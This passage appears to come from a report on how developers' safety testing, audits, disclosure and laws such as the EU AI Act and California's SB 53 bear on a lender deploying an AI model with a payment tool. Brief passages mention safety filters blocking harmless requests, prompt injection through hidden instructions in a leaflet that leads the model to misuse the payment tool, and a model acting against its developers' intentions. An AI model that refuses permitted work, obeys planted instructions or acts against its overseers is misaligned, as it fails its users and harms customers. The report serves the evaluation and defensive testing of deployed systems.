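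Transluce will mostly judge how good OpenAI's tests are, so its work is more like an audit of a red team than another red-team exercise. The ban on publishing results about internal models matters to anyone worried about what happens inside OpenAI, but less to a lender, which can only buy released models.

Critics say OpenAI's programme gives outsiders less than the "employee-like access" that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), the safety researcher Sydney Von Arx objects that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes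 the choice of assessors but agrees that the programme falls short of the promise. The objection about employees seems the strongest, because assessors can learn from staff, but not from test records, which tests are missing.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where early publication can help attackers, but a delay with no time limit would let a company hide a result.

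### Whether developers audit themselves

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for severe risks, a group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior management accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. The group is more like a lender's risk function than its internal auditors, because it helps shape the decisions.

OpenAI's yearly assessment of its Frontier Governance Framework comes closer to an internal audit. OpenAI checks whether the framework is still adequate, and if it finds that it hasn't followed the EU code, it draws up a plan to fix this. The framework doesn't specify who does the assessment or whether they are independent of the people who run the tests. The only audits it mentions by name concern information security, such as who can access the files that contain a model.

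Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers internal monitoring, how models are reviewed before staff use them, and the limits of Anthropic's own evidence. It also includes a review of the risk assessment written by Claude, which is not independent because Claude is the model being assessed. Anthropic's reviews can still produce unwelcome results. In September, the company raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from a model acting against its developers' intentions from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after recent incidents.

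Google DeepMind has a similar safety policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that such policies tend to share, including timetables for testing before and after deployment and plans for internal and external oversight. METR describes many of these features as intentions, so they are weaker evidence than a dated test result.

Companies can also change these policies. OpenAI began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August after its Astra model came close to the top risk level for hacking. The rewrite may be a sensible response to new evidence, but a company that revises its criteria when a model is close to meeting them should publish both versions and explain each difference.

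### What developers publish

Stanford HAI compared the published results for seven leading models on nine tests of ability and nine tests of safety or responsibility. Of the 63 possible results in each category, 36 (57%) were published for ability and five (8%) for safety or responsibility. Only Claude Opus 4.5 had more than two published results for safety or responsibility.

Stanford HAI notes that the companies run their own evaluations and red-teaming but rarely report results on a common set of tests, so a blank in the tables doesn't prove that nobody tested the model. A developer could publish 50 pages of safety results and still have nine blanks. The tables are stronger evidence that customers can't compare models on safety than that developers neglect safety. A lender choosing between three vendors would have to run the same tests on all three.

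The same report includes one set of comparable safety results, from the AILuminate benchmark. Several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" ratings under ordinary use, but every model tested did worse under deliberate attack. A vendor that quotes a safety rating should therefore say whether it applies to ordinary use or deliberate attack.

Companies also became less open in 2025, by one measure. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates developers out of 100 on what they disclose, rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. The index's questions and the companies it covers changed between editions, so the fall may overstate how much any one company cut back its disclosure. The effects of models after release were among the topics developers disclosed least about.

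Developers also disclose little about how they test agents. The 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, examined 30 agents and found no published internal safety results for 25 of them and no information about third-party testing for 23. The lender's assistant became an agent when it gained the payment tool, so a card about the underlying model may contain little about the risks the lender has added. Some developers disclose more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a system card that includes tests of agents' resistance to "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads.

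### What the law requires of developers

The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" (roughly, the most powerful ones) to evaluate those models, conduct and document adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. It doesn't specify how many attacks they must try or require a yearly audit.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, is more demanding. Signatories agree to use qualified independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or they can't find anyone suitable. In its published framework, OpenAI says only that it "may" seek outside input. That document is a summary, so OpenAI may have made firmer commitments to regulators, but the public wording doesn't guarantee customers an outside test of every model.

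The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Since 1 January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also report on each new frontier model when they release it, including how far they used outside evaluators, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law does not explicitly require red-teaming, nor does it require an independent audit. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for these companies, but the public can also hold them to their published frameworks.

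*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a group report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes the law as relying on companies to design their own practices while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. It notes that the law has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and argues that California needs to strengthen its arrangements for evaluation. OpenAI has backed two California bills, one on independent safety assessments and the other on standards for AI auditors.

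### What a deployer can use

Developers' tests are most useful to a lender for risks that come from the model alone. The lender couldn't test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, and doesn't need to if the vendor has done so competently. But a "low" risk rating in a system card usually refers to the risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework, for instance, covers severe harms such as a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage. A model with a low rating could therefore still cause serious harm to a lender, such as by revealing every customer's balance.

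| The lender's question | What the developer's tests offer | What the lender still has to test |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new version resist common attacks? | Results for the model, perhaps with different safeguards | The same attacks on the finished assistant |
| Will it refuse harmless requests? | A general account of what the filters block | Real customers' questions |
| Is its advice about late payments correct? | Little or nothing | Answers checked against the lender's own rules |
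| Can one customer reach another's account? | Nothing about the lender's tools | The balance and payment tools |
| Is somebody misusing it now? | Monitoring for misuse such as cyberattacks | Monitoring for fraud against its customers |

The last row is easy to overlook. A fraudster asking for a balance writes much the same message as the account's owner, and the developer can't tell them apart because only the lender has the necessary records.

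OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argues that governments should require developers, hosting companies, deployers and users each to secure the systems they control. Developers have an obvious interest in dividing responsibility this way, but the division is practical, since OpenAI can't test a payment tool it has never seen. It works less well for faults that arise from a combination of parts. If a leaflet with hidden instructions makes the model misuse the payment tool, the vendor controls the model and the lender controls the leaflet and the tool, so only the lender can test all three together.

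A system card can still help the lender plan that test. If the card reports weak resistance to hidden instructions, the testers should start with the documents the assistant reads. The lender should also check that the card covers the version and safeguards it is buying, and ask how the vendor will announce changes. Anthropic, for example, says that Fable 5.1's filters block some harmless requests, though fewer than Fable 5's did at launch. After an upgrade, the assistant might help a customer who explains how a scammer got into their account where the old version refused, or refuse where the old version helped. The lender would need to test the new version to find out.
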